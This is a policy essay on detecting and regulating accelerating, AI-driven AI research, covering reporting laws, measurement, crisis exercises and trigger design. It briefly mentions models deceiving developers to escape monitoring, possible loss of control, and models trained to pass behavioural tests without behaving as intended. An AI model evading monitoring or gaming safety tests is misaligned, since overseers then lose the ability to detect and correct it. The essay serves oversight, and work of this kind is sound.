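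Placing a real company on this scale would not be easy. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. That would probably put Anthropic at level 3, since level 4 begins somewhere around half. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so AI helped judge how much of the work AI was leading. A regulator would need a better way to measure how much AI leads before it could refuse anyone a licence.

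METR has proposed measuring the same thing without first setting a level. In March 2025 it advised the US government to track how far the leading American developers had automated their research. It also suggested preparing rules that would require reports on training runs above some scale, and stronger security above some level of capability. If officials had started measuring then, they would now have their own baseline and would depend less on the companies' accounts of how fast their research used to move.

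In another proposal, METR considered how the public could learn more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Privately briefing a few officials may be enough for the NSA to act, but it does not create common knowledge. METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it is to inform everyone else. Anthropic redacted much of the study, but METR had kept the right to say so and to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. This protection is modest but probably valuable, because readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing will at least not assume the published evidence is complete.

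### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for repeated ones, according to Zhang and colleagues. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share sale, and $3 million is about two millionths of that.

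In both states, the deadline runs from an incident. In California, incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a company's models begin to improve twice as fast, that alone is not an incident.

No law in California, New York or the European Union is known to impose a duty simply because AI progress has sped up, but three provisions come close. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company would therefore have to include an assessment that its own acceleration was dangerous, but would have nothing to summarise if it hadn't made one.

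SB 53 also gives some legal force to a company's own promises. If a developer writes an acceleration threshold into its published framework, it must do what the framework prescribes at that threshold. Anthropic's threshold could acquire legal effect this way, although it mainly changes what the company may assume in its safety arguments. A developer can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

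The European Union has a trigger that does not depend on an incident. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is simple, and the duty begins before the model is finished. But it covers only the size of one training run, so a company that doubles its pace through better methods does not have to give additional notice. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more useful for a takeoff because developers who sign it define tiers of risk by what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached.

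An Illinois law signed in July 2026 takes another approach, requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

| Law | What starts the duty | Time allowed | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report it |
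| California SB 53 | An assessment of risk from internal use | Usually three months | Send a summary |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Report it |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | Notify the Commission and meet extra safety duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar | One year | Undergo an audit |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, it grows by about 2% in 72 hours, 10% in 15 days, and tenfold between annual audits (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Legislators who want to catch a takeoff would therefore gain much more by letting something other than an incident start a reporting deadline than by cutting 15 days to three.

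The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this in the most drastic way. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would therefore apply before any harm occurred. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill reaches systems already in use. If that is correct, the traits cannot be used to warn of an emergency, because they are already present. They would still serve the sponsors' purpose of stopping development now. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That bill would need a definition of self-improvement, and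 the institute working to find one reports no consensus.

### Rehearsing an ambiguous crisis

Exercises can show how officials behave when the evidence is unclear. In RAND's 2025 "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants played the president's senior national security advisers during severe cyberattacks on the United States. At first they did not know whether the attacks came from a foreign state, some other group or AI systems outside human control. They spent much of the discussion on that question, because a threat of retaliation might deter a government but would not deter a runaway program.

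The participants knew they were in an emergency, however, and were unsure only of its cause. Kennedy's advisers in October 1962 knew who had put the missiles in Cuba but had to decide how much it mattered. Officials in a takeoff might be unsure both of the cause and of how serious the situation was.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run rival governments and AI companies, comes closer to a gradual build-up because capabilities advance each turn. People who had run 43 games over four years reported in 2024 that races between players were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. However, players know the game is about AI and expect it to become dangerous before the end, while a real cabinet would also be dealing with other matters, such as a budget, a war or a by-election.

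A better test would give groups of officials a study like METR's from November, which has a wide range of estimates and some redactions, and in which nobody was hurt. Half of the groups could also receive a rule, written a year earlier, on what to do at a factor of 2. If those groups acted sooner than the others, that would be direct evidence for fixing triggers in advance. The exercise would cost far less than one mistaken pause, and it could start from the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024.

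### How companies could get round a threshold

A company that would lose a lot by crossing a threshold has reason to choose a measurement that keeps it below. Zhang and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development gives AI companies strong incentives for superficial compliance. If a company could choose how to measure acceleration after seeing the results, it could report very different factors without falsifying anything. In November 2026 METR examined OpenAI data on how well the company's models predict text during the first stage of training, and found that the error had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–25. Anthropic's capability index gave a factor of 1.9, and METR's time horizons showed no further speed-up during 2026.

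Fixing the measure and the baseline before anyone knows the results prevents some evasion but encourages developers to train for the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the test it promised, but this is of little use if the test is poor.

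Outside evaluators could keep their tests secret and change them often. Governments already have some of the necessary staff. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute and America's standards agency both evaluate abilities relevant to automated AI research. Salvaggio is less comfortable with METR, which he describes as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors. Money does not seem to be METR's main constraint, since in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It still needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models, and only a law could remove that requirement.

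A duty to disclose dangerous findings can also give a company a reason not to look for them. The remedy is to make the search compulsory. The EU code is a step toward this. It calls for developers to define "trigger points", such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development, at which they must run further tests regardless of what they expect to find.

Companies can also set a threshold that never constrains them, or commit to no action when it is crossed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model. By December 2025 eight had published no framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing problems of collective action. This is a serious reason, since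 a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But it makes a voluntary threshold weakest when rivals are closest, which is when a takeoff would be hardest to stop. A law that binds every large developer in a country removes much of this excuse for companies worried about domestic rivals, but none of it for those worried about foreign ones.

### False alarms and the space below the line

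Pre-set triggers will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong, as Sahm's recession indicator seems to have done in 2024. After two or three false alarms, legislators may repeal the rule or learn to ignore it. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the rule makes people do. Suppose a disaster would do 50 units of harm and a pause that would prevent it does 1. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 2%. An outside inspection that does 0.01 units of harm and has an even chance of leading to action in time is worthwhile above 0.04%. A hundred inspections that found nothing would do as much harm as one unnecessary pause.

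A false alarm from an agreed rule may also do less harm to the people involved. An adviser who persuades a president to halt an industry and turns out to be wrong loses influence, but may keep it if the job was only to report that an index had passed the level Congress wrote into law.

An exact line can falsely reassure readers when an indicator is just below it. Anthropic's public "not yet" in August was consistent with a leading indicator at 1.97. Nothing important happens between 1.97 and 2, but a reader could reasonably have put the report aside until the next one. Publishing the distance to the line every month, as Grace suggested in 2021, would help, and so would an earlier warning level. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework has "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release.

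Vague thresholds carry the opposite danger. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, METR's policy director worried that moving away from "binary thresholds" could allow a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises in steps too small for anyone to object to. With a definite threshold, a company at least has to explain its decision to stop or continue.

### Several indicators and graduated steps

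Regulators could combine several indicators and set a stronger response for each additional one that crosses its threshold. Suppose there are three, and in any quarter each has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and a 60% chance of detecting a real acceleration. If their errors are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Rule | False alarm | Real acceleration detected | Possible response |
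|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 60% | |
| At least one of three | 14% | 94% | Monthly reports to a government agency |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 65% | An outside team with full access |
| All three | 0.01% | 22% | A pause, unless the company shows that it is unnecessary |

Requiring two of the three indicators gives fewer false alarms than relying on one and detects slightly more real accelerations. The rule that misses the most accelerations triggers the most burdensome response, and the rule that rarely misses them triggers a less burdensome one. A company would also find it harder to game the trigger, because it would have to distort several measures at once.

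The advantage shrinks if the indicators share faults. Three indexes built from the same saturated tests would tend to fail together, and in the extreme case would be no more useful than one. A good panel would therefore mix different kinds of evidence, such as scores on secret tests, the share of research that AI leads, and the computing power a company devotes to its own agents.

By November 2026 such a panel would have given a mixed reading. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's training data both showed faster progress. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Ginns and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that the days of work its agents did per researcher grew elevenfold in five months. Growth in time horizons had not sped up further, and Google DeepMind reported a steady index in October. This evidence would easily have justified sending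 in an outside team whose findings the companies could not redact. It would not have proved that a takeoff had begun, and an automatic pause would have been hard to justify.

Graduated steps also have a weakness. Each modest measure lets officials say they have responded, so they may keep taking modest measures while the situation gets worse, as authorities do in a creeping crisis. The heaviest step, a pause, therefore needs to begin by default, just as the lightest does. If a minister has to order the pause after all three indicators cross their thresholds, the minister will wait to be sure. An automatic pause that the minister can lift only by signing an order would instead require the minister to justify carrying on.
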